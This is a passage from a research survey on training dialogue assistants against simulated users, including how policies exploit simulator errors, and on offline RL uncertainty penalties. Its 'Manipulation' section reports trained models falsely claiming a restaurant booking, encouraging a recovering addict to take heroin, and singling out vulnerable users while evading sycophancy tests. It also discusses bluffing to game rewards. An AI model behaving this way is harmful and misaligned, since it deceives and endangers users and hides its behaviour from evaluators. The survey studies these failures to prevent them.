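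The team also tested four policies on people, with 250 conversations each. From each group they chose the policy that had done best with the neural simulator and the one that had done best with the agenda simulator. The two agenda-trained policies succeeded in 90.0% and 88.5% of conversations, far above the 45.5% a developer would have expected from the neural simulator. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the human users judged success, every request had a solution, and one of the two policies had scored an unusually high 71.5% with the neural simulator. Still, the agenda-trained policies were clearly usable. When a policy does much worse on a second simulator, the cause can be oddities in that simulator as much as in the policy.

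Of the two neural-trained policies in the human trial, the one trained for 4,000 dialogues succeeded with people 91.8% of the time, and the one trained for 1,000 succeeded 93.4% of the time. Overfitting could explain the lower success rate after longer training, but with 250 conversations per policy, the 1.6-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3 points.

### A drop in document editing

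Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in May 2026 with present-day language models. They trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, as the assistant on two tasks. In the first, it helped a user revise a document, and the reward was BLEU, which measures how closely the final document's wording matches a reference version. In the second, it worked through math problems with a user, and the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

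The researchers compared two simulated users, both based on Qwen2.5-7B. One was a prompted simulator. The other, which they call calibrated, had first trained on example conversations. After training the assistants, the researchers tested them on 200 tasks of each kind with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user. The results are averages over three runs, with standard deviations:

| Assistant | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
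|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3% ± 0.6 |
| Trained on recorded conversations | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0% ± 0.0 |
| Trained with the prompted simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3% ± 3.4 |
| Trained with the calibrated simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5% ± 1.3 |

In editing, training with the prompted simulator left the assistant 6.1 points worse than no training, a drop several times the variation between runs. In mathematics, training with the same kind of simulator helped. The calibrated simulator gained a further 2.2 points, which is less than the prompted simulator's standard deviation. So a poor simulator can damage a policy on one task and do no visible harm on another.

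Wang and colleagues don't explain the drop in editing. They argue in general terms that policies learn to exploit sycophantic simulators, but that wouldn't fit this reward very well. BLEU compares two documents, so praise from the simulated user doesn't raise the assistant's score. If the simulator approved a poor draft and ended the conversation early, the score would stay low. Leaked text would help the assistant much more. The simulated user has the finished document in its prompt, and an assistant that learned to coax out passages could copy them and raise its BLEU score directly. This habit would be useless with a user who didn't reveal the text.

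That is a guess, and the published results can't confirm it. After training with the prompted simulator, the assistant's average output in the editing task grew from about 2,470 to 4,000 tokens (word fragments), so its behaviour clearly changed. But the paper's detailed case studies cover only mathematics, and they compare the untrained assistant with the one trained with the calibrated simulator, not the one that got worse. The calibrated simulator's assistant reads nested square roots and counts probabilities correctly, which is evidence of better mathematics. The results also leave out how well the assistant that got worse scored with its own training simulator, so it isn't certain that it gained anything there. Counting how often the simulated user quoted the reference document, early and late in training, would settle the question of leaks.

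Wang and colleagues describe the calibrated simulator's training data as real human interactions, but according to the appendix, Qwen3-235B played the user in all 1,860 mathematics conversations and all 16,028 editing conversations. The same model then played the user in the final tests and judged the mathematics answers. The calibrated simulator was therefore an imitation of the test user. The experiment shows that training with an imitation of the test user works better than training with a different user, but it provides no evidence about human users.

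### Learning to persuade GPT-5.5

The detailed results of the MIMESIS paper include a less noticed case. Phan and colleagues trained an assistant based on Qwen3-8B on five kinds of task, once with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user and once with MIMESIS. They then tested both assistants and the untrained one on nine other simulators. Training with GPT-5.5 raised the average score over eight kinds of task from about 18.5 to 26.1.

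On persuasion, however, training on GPT-5.5 made the assistant worse, even though persuasion was one of the five training tasks. The trained assistant was less persuasive than the untrained one with all eight test users that played the person being persuaded, and its average score fell from 44.0 to 34.6. The ninth test user, Claude Opus 5, refused to play that role.

The choice of simulator seems to account for most of the 9.4-point loss on persuasion. Training on five tasks at once could have improved the other four at the expense of persuasion, but the assistant that trained with MIMESIS practised the same five tasks, and its average persuasion score of 43.7 was almost the same as before training. That average combines gains with some test users and losses with others.

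One would expect this result if the policy had learned tactics that persuade GPT-5.5 but not other simulators. The problem is likely to appear in persuasion tasks because the outcome depends so heavily on the user's reaction. But the evidence has the same gaps as before. The results don't include the trained assistant's persuasion score with GPT-5.5, an analysis of the assistant's arguments, or any measure of how much scores vary between training runs. No people took part, so real users might have found the trained assistant more convincing than the test simulators did.

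### Manipulation that real people might reward

The transcripts that show exploitation most directly come from a different kind of experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn the approval of simulated users, much as a company might train on thumbs-up ratings. In each round, the model held conversations, and a second language model rated them as the user would. The researchers then trained the model to make the best-rated conversations more likely and the worst-rated less likely, and repeated the process with the updated model.

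In one setting, the user asks for a booking, but the assistant's booking tool fails and the user can't see the tool's messages. In a published transcript, a couple want a table at a rooftop restaurant for their anniversary. The tool returns an error and an instruction not to give false information, but the trained assistant tells the couple that it has booked the table and wishes them a wonderful evening. In other conversations, trained assistants encourage a chef recovering from heroin addiction to take "a small hit" before a critic's visit, and tell a transplant patient that missing one dose of an immunosuppressant would hardly matter.

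The models also learned to choose their targets. When only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else. Some invented numbers show why training favours this. Suppose 98% of users rate honest advice at 0.8 and harmful encouragement at 0.2, while the remaining 2% rate honest advice at 0.3 and encouragement at 0.9. The average rating for each strategy is then

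$$\text{honest with everyone: }0.98\times0.8+0.02\times0.3=0.790$$

$$\text{encouraging everyone: }0.98\times0.2+0.02\times0.9=0.214$$

$$\text{encouraging only the 2\%: }0.98\times0.8+0.02\times0.9=0.802$$

Encouraging every user would be disastrous, so a policy would stay honest if it couldn't tell users apart. When it can, it does best by targeting the few who are vulnerable. This raises the average rating by only 0.012, which a developer could easily miss, but triples the rating in conversations with vulnerable users.

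Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety training into the process and using language models to filter out harmful conversations before each update. Both remedies helped in some settings but backfired in others, and some models switched to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training.

These results show that a policy can learn to exploit simulated users in specific, recognisable ways, but not that it exploited an error in the simulator. A real couple who read that their table was booked would probably also thank the assistant, and find out only at the restaurant that it wasn't. If so, the simulator predicted their reaction correctly, and the fault lies in a reward that counts their thanks. Williams and colleagues make a similar argument. They don't claim that their simulated feedback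 represents most users, but they consider it plausible for a minority, because people like to hear their views confirmed, can't see what a chatbot does behind the scenes, and often give feedback before any harm appears.

An accurate simulator of gullible people would therefore reward the same manipulation, and making simulators more realistic could even introduce it. If every simulated user is sensible, the policy has no incentive to target vulnerable people. Including a realistic 2% who respond badly to honest advice creates that incentive. As with bluffing, the reward has to change, for example by scoring whether the booking exists.

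Some of the learned behaviour may still have depended on simulator errors. Many people recovering from addiction would be alarmed if a chatbot recommended heroin, but a language model simulating one might not respond that way. The researchers found Llama-3-8B too unrealistic to supply feedback in the setting where users act on the advice, and used GPT-4o-mini there instead. Without ratings from real users, there is no way to tell how much of the manipulation exploits the simulator and how much would work on people.

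### How strong is the case?

To demonstrate exploitation convincingly, a single experiment would need to show that the policy's score with its training simulator rises, that its performance with people falls or stays flat, and that it relies on a simulator reaction that real users don't have. None of these four experiments shows all three. Kreyssig and colleagues tested their policies on people but didn't look for such a reaction, while Williams and colleagues found reactions that their policies relied on but didn't check them against people. The editing and persuasion experiments did neither, and their evidence is a drop in performance when one language model replaces another.

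It is well established that training can produce gains that hold only with the simulator used in training. This has happened in both small restaurant systems and modern language models, and Wang and colleagues and Phan and colleagues both found cases in which training made the assistant worse with other simulated users. Suh and colleagues, whose study included people, also found that high simulated reward didn't ensure a better assistant. Exploitation is a likely cause of at least some of these results, since reinforcement learning reinforces whatever scores well and the simulators make many errors. But the experiments don't show how often exploitation happens, and a developer who sees a similar drop can't assume it is the cause.

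## Do simulators fitted to human conversations produce assistants that help real people?

The strongest evidence that they do comes from an experiment by Suh and colleagues, in which people compared assistants that differed only in the simulator used to train them. People preferred an assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator to the untrained version in 58% of comparisons. An assistant trained with a prompted simulator did no better than the untrained version. But the experiment covered only writing tasks and small models, and an earlier study with people got good results from a prompted simulator.

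### Changing only the simulator

Every assistant in the experiment started as the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The algorithm, the scoring instructions and the two judges also stayed the same. Each training run took about 300 steps and around 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five turns.

Suh and colleagues built four simulators from one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The basic prompted simulator receives a goal and instructions, such as to avoid giving too much detail, and writes all the user's messages. The second uses the same prompt but takes its opening message from a real WildChat conversation. The third adds a randomly chosen personality to the second's setup, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fourth, the fine-tuned simulator, was trained on the user messages in about 269,000 WildChat conversations and also starts from a real opening message.

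For the human test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two assistants at once. Both assistants answered each message, the participant picked the better answer, and the conversation continued from there for at least five turns. With ties counted as half a win, the results were:

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic prompted simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
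| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against basic prompted | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The participants described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, though some found its replies too long or too literary. They often called the other assistant's replies stiff and full of bullet points.

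The confidence intervals cover variation between conversations but not between training runs, and people tested only one assistant per simulator. A lucky run is a less likely explanation because the simulators ranked in the same order on an automatic test in a second set of runs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In Kreyssig and colleagues' trial with people, the policies trained on a fitted simulator also did slightly better, which is weaker evidence in the same direction.

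### How much of the gain comes from fine-tuning?

The two simulators used to train the assistants in the human test differ in fine-tuning, but the basic prompted one also invents its opening messages, so an assistant trained with it gets no examples of how real people start a conversation. The automatic test, WildBench, helps separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of real opening messages. It contains 1,024 real conversations that were not used to train the simulators or assistants. The assistant writes one reply to each, and three language models not used in training check the reply against about 11 requirements.

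| How the assistant was trained | Requirements met | Wins against untrained, WildBench | Wins against untrained, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.1% | – | – |
| Basic prompted simulator | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompted, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% | not tested |
| Prompted, real openings and personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
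| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% | not tested |

Starting from real opening messages accounts for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between the basic prompted simulator and the fine-tuned one. The other 4.9 points are the better estimate of what fine-tuning adds, because they separate two simulators that both start from real messages. If the same held for people, a prompted simulator with real openings would have closed part of the gap in the human test.

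The last row of the table shows an assistant that Suh and colleagues trained without a simulator, on recorded conversations one turn at a time, with the same judges scoring each new reply. It beat every assistant trained with a prompted simulator and roughly tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of their direct comparisons. WildBench favours this method because the test and the training both use single replies to recorded conversations. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. That is a small gain for the extra computing, and no people compared the two assistants. A developer who has good logs should therefore try training on them directly before building a simulator. A prompted simulator will probably do worse than either direct training or a fine-tuned simulator.

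The benefits of fine-tuning also depend on the task. Using the fine-tuned simulator instead of the basic prompted one raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The choice of simulator also mattered much more in editing than in mathematics in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A good edit depends on what the user wants, while a mathematics answer is right or wrong however the user behaves. The human test used only writing tasks, so its 58% comes from the kind of task where a realistic simulator helps most.

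### Larger simulators

Suh and colleagues tested whether prompted simulators do badly only because the underlying model is too weak to play a convincing person. They repeated the training with larger models, using the prompted simulator with personalities, the best of the three. With a newer 14-billion-parameter model, the resulting assistant met 57.5% of requirements, almost the same share as before. With a 32-billion-parameter model it met 59.2%, which was not a significant gain. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. Even the smallest fine-tuned simulator therefore produced an assistant at least as good as the one trained with the largest prompted simulator.

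A more capable model writes more fluently when told to play a user, but real users are often not fluent. Fine-tuning directs the extra capacity toward predicting what people actually write. The evidence for this comes mostly from the largest simulator, since the assistants trained with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter simulators were statistically tied.

Improvements in the assistant also weren't proportional to improvements in how well the simulator predicted human messages. Perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the real text, fell from 4.85 to 4.22 between the small and medium simulators, and the assistant gained 0.8 points. Perplexity then fell by only another 0.21, and the assistant gained 3.3 points. Among other measures of realism, how well a simulator matched the length of people's messages, or when they ended a conversation, roughly tracked the quality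 of the resulting assistant, but how well it matched their capitalisation didn't.

### Pairing each assistant with other simulators

Suh and colleagues also tested every assistant with every simulator, plus one that no assistant had met in training. They fitted this held-out simulator to later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. Scores are out of 100, and each column is an assistant:

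| User played by | Untrained | Basic prompted | Prompted, real openings | Prompted, personalities | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Prompted, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Prompted, personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Held-out fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

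The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator has the highest score in every row, even when a prompted simulator plays the user. It gained 21.6 points over the untrained assistant with its own simulator and 21.7 with the held-out one. The assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator gained 20.0 points with its own simulator but only 11.9 with the held-out one. A developer who tested each assistant only with the simulator used to train it would have seen similar gains.

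The held-out simulator is similar to the fine-tuned one because both use the same underlying model and recipe and simulate users of the same website. The human test is therefore better evidence that the gains carry over to unfamiliar users.

Comparing the table with the human test also shows that a judge's score can be a poor guide to what people like. The assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator gained about 12 points with both fine-tuned simulators, but people liked it no better than the untrained one. The table uses the same judges as the assistant's training, so part of the gain may come from a style that those judges score highly. WildBench, which used different judges, showed only a small improvement.

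If the assistant had learned tricks that real users dislike, people should have preferred the untrained version. They had no preference, which is better explained by training that failed to transfer to real users, or that taught a mix of good and bad habits, than by harmful exploitation of the simulator.

The choice of training simulator seems to matter more in longer conversations. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, longer conversations scored lower, and scores fell faster for the assistant trained on the prompted simulator with real openings than for the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator. When that prompted simulator played the user, the gap between the assistants stayed about the same at every length. Conversations may run long because something has already gone wrong, so length and difficulty are hard to separate. In the human test, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned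 simulator also tended to increase its lead over the conversation, but the trend is uncertain because there were only about 90 comparisons per turn.

### When a prompted simulator did help people

In *COLLABLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GPT-4o-mini prompted to play the user. They then asked 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants: the trained model, the original model, or the original model instructed to ask questions. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Of its users, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% for the original model.

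This seems to contradict Suh and colleagues' result. The type of task can't explain the conflict, because Suh and colleagues based their human test on this study and used the same three kinds of writing. They also copied the simulator's prompt, but used it with a different model.

The reward is a more likely explanation. Suh and colleagues' judges gave each conversation a general score for helpfulness. Wu and colleagues used a sum of three parts:

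$$R=S(\text{result},\text{reference})-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},1)+R_{\text{interactivity}}$$

The reward has three parts. The first compares the result with a reference, such as a published article, the second penalizes long conversations, and the third is a judge's rating of how well the assistant engages the user. The reference ties the reward to something an overly agreeable simulated user can't change, and the length penalty discourages padding.

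Training had its largest effect on the interactivity rating, which directly rewards asking questions. In simulated document writing, the best version's interactivity score doubled from 46 to 92, while its similarity to the reference rose only from 32.2 to 36.8. Among real users, 63.8% found the trained assistant highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the original model. But some of its questions were unnecessary. On a separate test of ambiguous and clear questions, the trained model asked for clarification in about 28% of the clear cases, up from about 10% before training. One participant complained that it "asked me to repeat information I had already given it". Training with a patient simulated user does little to discourage such questions.

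How the studies measured success may also matter. Wu and colleagues' participants used one assistant for the whole conversation and then rated it. Suh and colleagues' participants chose between two replies at every turn, so they could be choosing between a clarifying question and a finished draft. The question's benefits came later, in a conversation that both assistants shared. This design probably undervalues clarifying questions, which Wu and colleagues trained their assistant to ask. It can't be the full explanation, because the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won under the same rules.

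The effects of model size and training method are harder to assess. Wu and colleagues started from a larger model, though Suh and colleagues' results barely changed between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, whereas Suh and colleagues updated the whole model. Training only added weights gives a policy less opportunity to adapt to a simulator's peculiarities, but neither team tested whether this mattered.

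The two results can both be right. A prompted simulator can help an assistant learn a useful habit if the assistant is rewarded for it, but training with a fine-tuned simulator might have worked better. Wu and colleagues' human study can't show whether it would have, because the study included no assistant trained with another simulator. Training assistants with Wu and colleagues' reward and each of Suh and colleagues' four simulators would allow that comparison.

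### Teaching a simulator to be difficult

Fine-tuning on logs teaches a simulator what people write, but not why. MIMESIS, Phan and colleagues' simulator from October 2026, adds the reasons. Its training has three stages:

1. A Qwen model with 4 or 9 billion parameters learns to predict users' messages in recorded conversations.
2. It then trains on ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which people explained why they sent each message and how they reacted to the reply. From this, the model learns to write a private thought before each message. The assistant never sees the thought.
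3. Reinforcement learning improves the model on a range of simulation tasks, including one in which it must display one of the 13 awkward habits. A simulated customer might judge the answer by a standard it never mentions, for example.

In the task on awkward habits, the simulator talks to a fixed customer-service assistant. The simulator scores well if it shows the habit at a suitable moment, sounds natural and keeps to the facts of the case, and loses points for announcing the habit instead of acting on it. On a benchmark that compares simulated users with real ones over whole conversations, the larger MIMESIS scored 94.0 out of 100, while the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5, scored 80.6. Most of the difference came from how the simulated users gave out information and paced the conversation. Several models could already portray a consistent personality.

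Phan and colleagues then froze the simulator and trained assistants with it. Across eight kinds of task and nine held-out simulators, the average score was 29.54 after training with MIMESIS and 26.10 after training with GPT-5.5. Training with MIMESIS gave a higher score with every held-out simulator, by between 1.5 and 4.6 points. Even with GPT-5.6, the successor to GPT-5.5, the assistant trained with MIMESIS scored 31.10, compared with 26.85 for the one trained with GPT-5.5.

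Another method raised the average to 31.09 by using the simulator's private thoughts. After each reply, a coaching model reads the simulated user's thought and next message, then writes a short note on what the assistant should have done differently. A copy of the assistant is given the note and rescores the original reply. Training reinforces the words to which this copy assigns a higher probability than the assistant did without the note.

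All these tests used simulated users, so they show that MIMESIS prepares an assistant for a variety of language models. We don't know whether it also prepares one for people. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the simulator's different qualities. MIMESIS is more realistic than GPT-5.5, but it is also more varied and harder to please, and practice with difficult users might help even if no real person behaved like them.

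### When the simulated user is also the judge

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, also from October 2026, goes further by having the simulator supply the reward. Before each message, the simulator writes a hidden assessment of the assistant's last reply, with a first-person thought and a rating from 1 to 5. To create training examples, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro read WildChat conversations and infer what each user had thought. The ratings are therefore a language model's guesses rather than ratings given by WildChat users.

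The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant in five ways and tested each result on WildBench, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge:

| Simulator | Source of reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Simulator's own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned with hidden assessments | Separate judge | 41.1% |
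| Fine-tuned with hidden assessments | Simulator's own ratings | 41.4% |

Training improved every assistant by at least 11 points, but the best and worst simulators are only 1.6 points apart. The standard deviations reach almost 1 point and leave out variation between training runs, because they come from sampling the same trained model three times. The clearest benefit of using the simulator's own ratings is that removing the separate judge cut computing by more than half.

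The paper presents these results as consistent with Suh and colleagues' findings. Both experiments favored the fine-tuned simulator, but by very different margins. Suh and colleagues ran the same comparison with the same starting model and real opening messages. Their assistant improved by 4.3 points with the prompted simulator and 9.4 with the fine-tuned one, a gap of 5.1 points. In the newer experiment, the gains with a separate judge were 11.0 and 11.8, a gap of 0.8.

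The timing of the reward might explain this. Suh and colleagues scored the finished conversation, while the newer experiment scored every reply. When a judge scores each reply, the assistant can learn a lot without depending on what the user does next, so the choice of simulator matters less. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant on recorded conversations, without a simulator, and it performed well, which fits this explanation. But the newer experiment also used smaller simulators, so this is only a guess.

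Merging the user and the judge removes a safeguard. In the Ask or Bluff example, simulated customers accept 60% of wrong answers, so bluffing earns 0.76 and asking earns 0.70. Suppose the assistant is rewarded only if a separate judge also approves the answer, and the judge catches half of the wrong answers that customers accept. Bluffing then earns

$$0.4+0.6\times0.6\times0.5=0.58$$

and training favours asking. The judge doesn't even have to be good, because catching just over one in six of these wrong answers is enough. But if the rating comes from the simulated customer, a customer who is fooled will usually give a high rating as well, and bluffing still earns about 0.76. A separate judge gives this protection only if it makes different mistakes from the simulator. A judge that takes the customer's thanks as proof of success adds very little.

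The hidden assessments add to the risk because the researchers told Gemini to consider only what the user could realistically notice. This makes the simulated user more lifelike, but it also lets the assistant get full reward despite a failure the user can't see, such as never making a restaurant booking.

The simulator's ratings are also only a rough guide to what people think. On 909 conversations rated by people, the simulator used in training had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A prompted simulator of the same size had a correlation of 0.24. For conversations about writing documents, the trained simulator's correlation was only 0.27. A policy could therefore raise its simulated ratings a lot without pleasing real users.

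The experiment found no sign of this. Assistants trained on the simulators' own ratings did at least as well on WildBench as those trained with a separate judge. But Gemini wrote the assessments used to train the fine-tuned simulator to give ratings, and it also judged the final test, so the test would miss any bias the simulator shares with Gemini. WildBench also has the assistant write only one reply to a fixed conversation, so it can't show whether the assistant misleads users over several turns.

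### Realism over a whole conversation

In ordinary fine-tuning, the simulator learns to predict each message from the real messages before it. In use, it has to continue from its own earlier messages, so small oddities accumulate however much data it is trained on. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) corrected this with adversarial training, in which one model learns to detect simulated messages and another learns to avoid detection.

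They worked with real conversations from Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company Slingshot AI. A detector reads a conversation and estimates after each user message how likely it is to be real. The score for a message is the change in the log-odds of that estimate. If a message lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.5, for instance, its score is

$$\log\frac{0.5}{0.5}-\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx-1.39$$

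The simulator writes eight alternatives to each of the two worst messages in a simulated conversation, and it is trained to prefer the most convincing alternative to the least convincing. A new detector then trains on the improved simulator's conversations, and the cycle repeats.

Human judges who saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side picked the real one 67% of the time after fine-tuning alone, and 55% of the time after three rounds of extra training. Guessing would give 50%. The test was fairly demanding because the judges were team members who already knew the simulators' habits. The extra training also restored some of the variety in wording that fine-tuning on more data had removed.

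Zhu and colleagues also tested how well each simulator predicts chatbots' failures, which is more useful for developers to know. They ran each simulator with 14 chatbots and compared the failure rates with those in real conversations. The correlation was 0.53 for the simulator with fine-tuning alone, and 0.82 and 0.78 after the second and third rounds. A prompted Llama model reached 0.63, so the simulator with fine-tuning alone was no better at ranking the chatbots, although it came much closer to the real failure rate overall. With only 14 chatbots, these correlations are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for 0.53 runs from about 0 to 0.83. They did not train an assistant with the simulator, leaving that to future work.

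*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also trained a simulator on whole conversations, but rewarded it for following the course of a real one. The data came from customer-service chats in which a business wanted customers to leave their contact details. Another language model rated the customer's interest at each turn. The simulator received more reward if its interest ended at the same level as the real customer's and rose and fell in a similar pattern, even at a different pace. Among the real customers, 51% left their details. When general-purpose models played the same customers, the rate ranged from 6% to 80%, depending on the model. A sales assistant trained with the most willing of these models would be rewarded for almost any approach, while one trained with the least willing would get very little reward to learn from.

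### What the logs can't teach

Chen and colleagues tested their simulator with the assistant the business uses online. This test suits a developer who wants to reproduce today's conversations, but training changes the assistant, and the test doesn't cover conversations with the changed version. Adversarial training has the same limit because a detector can compare simulated conversations only with existing real ones.

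The effect of changing the assistant can be written down. Let $e(h_t)$ be the simulator's error after a conversation $h_t$ that contains $t$ assistant replies. Real users respond to a given conversation in the same way whichever assistant produced it, so only the assistants' own probabilities separate the average errors under the old and new policies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[e(h_t)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[e(h_t)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid s_i)}\right]$$

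Fine-tuning keeps the simulator's error low on average over the old assistant's conversations. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to give each of five replies in a conversation, it produces that conversation $2^5=32$ times as often. A simulator error that affects one logged conversation in a thousand could then affect about 3% of the new ones. If the old assistant would never have given one of the replies, the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's has a zero denominator, and the logs put no limit on the error.

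Language models generalise, so the error may stay small in conversations unlike the logged ones. Suh and colleagues trained their simulator on conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it still improved a Qwen assistant that real users then preferred. That may have been a favourable case, because a 3-billion-parameter assistant probably becomes more like GPT-4 as it improves, which brings its conversations closer to the logged ones. Improving a current leading model would have the opposite effect. Suh and colleagues warn that a changing assistant may lead their simulator into unfamiliar conversations and exploit its mistakes there.

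Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies for one source of this problem, the labels that encode how the old assistant behaved:

- Use only labels that were settled before the conversation began, such as the user's original request.
- Have the simulator generate the user's current mood at each turn, based only on what has happened so far.
- Tell the simulator which assistant it is talking to, by making that assistant's policy one of its inputs.

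The first two remedies work well together. The developer specifies a customer with little patience, and whether the customer becomes frustrated then depends on what the assistant does. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that either remedy removes the bias that the labels cause, and report that simulators based on these remedies performed well with unfamiliar assistants on two dialogue datasets. The proof doesn't cover gaps in the logs, however. If no impatient customer in the data ever received a confident wrong answer, the simulator's prediction of how one would react is still a guess.

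To find out, developers have to fit a simulator to conversations with one assistant and check whether it behaves like real people using an assistant that acts differently. *ConvApparel* (2026), a dataset and set of tests for simulated shoppers, calls this counterfactual validation. Some of the data for such a test is already public. Developers could fit a simulator to the early WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, give it the later ones with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, and compare its next messages with what users wrote. If its accuracy fell sharply between two generations of the same company's models, it would be a poor guide to how people will react to an assistant changed by reinforcement learning.

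## What has offline reinforcement learning shown about uncertainty penalties and ensembles?

An uncertainty penalty can stop a policy from exploiting a learned model's errors, and on some simulated robot tasks training fails without one. The penalty lowers the reward wherever the model has too little data to predict well. Researchers usually look for those places by comparing the predictions of several neural networks, but this isn't guaranteed to find them. The results also depend heavily on settings that researchers tend to choose by testing in the real environment.

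Nearly all of this evidence comes from the D4RL benchmark, which contains recorded movements of simulated robots such as a one-legged hopper and a running "half-cheetah". A score of 0 matches random movement and 100 matches an expert. The "real" environment in these experiments is a physics simulator, and the learned model is a neural network that imitates it. Researchers can therefore measure exactly how wrong the learned model is, which they can't do when the model imitates human users.

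Exploitation is easier to see in offline reinforcement learning than in dialogue. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained robot policies in a learned model with no safeguard. The policies improved at first, but their real performance could drop quickly after a few hundred updates with the hopper, the half-cheetah and a two-legged walker.

### Deriving the penalty

The best-known penalty comes from *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020). Its derivation starts from the gap between a policy's return in the learned model, $J_{\text{sim}}$, and its return in the real environment, $J_{\text{real}}$. Each return is a discounted sum that multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

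Imagine running the policy in the model for the first $j$ steps and in the real environment from then on. With $j=0$ this gives the real return, and as $j$ grows it approaches the model's return. Raising $j$ by one replaces a single real step with a modelled one, which matters only because the policy may land in a different state. If $V(s)$ is the return the policy would really earn from state $s$ onwards, the effect of that one replacement is

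$$G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}[V(s')]$$

Adding up the replacements gives the whole gap:

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)=\gamma\,\bar{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{sim}}\big[G(s,a)\big]$$

where $\bar{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{sim}}$ is the discounted sum over all the steps of a rollout in the model, averaged over rollouts.

Nobody knows $V$, but it has a limit. If no single reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, $V$ can't exceed $c=r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so $|G|$ is at most $c$ times the distance between the model's predictions and the truth. Suppose a function $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as that distance for every state and action. Setting $\lambda=\gamma c$ then gives

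$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\ge\;\bar{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{sim}}\big[r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the policy's return in the same model with a penalty of $\lambda u$ subtracted from every reward. The policy's return in the real environment must be at least this high.

Unlike the limit that Wang and colleagues proved for simulated users, this one averages over rollouts in the model, which training already produces. However, $u$ is still unknown, because measuring the model's error requires the real environment.

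A second result limits what this caution can cost. For the policy $\hat\pi$ that does best in the penalised model, and any alternative $\pi$,

$$J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-2\lambda\,\bar{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{sim}}[u(s,a)]$$

where the average follows the alternative policy. The factor of 2 arises because the penalty lowers the alternative's score, and the model may already have underrated it by the same amount. Training can therefore miss a good policy, but only if that policy relies on uncertain predictions.

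In the Ask or Bluff example, Bluff scores 0.76 with simulated customers and Ask scores 0.70. If the total penalty were 0.30 for Bluff, which is how much the simulation overstates its score, and 0.02 for Ask, the scores would become 0.46 and 0.68, and training would favour asking. The penalty estimates could be far off and still produce this result, because Bluff's penalty only has to exceed Ask's by more than 0.06.

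The theoretical value of $\lambda$ is extremely conservative. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda$ is 99, so an error distance of 0.01 cancels almost the whole reward for a step. In practice, Yu, Thomas and colleagues tuned $\lambda$, using values from 0.5 to 5 on D4RL.

### How MOPO trains a policy

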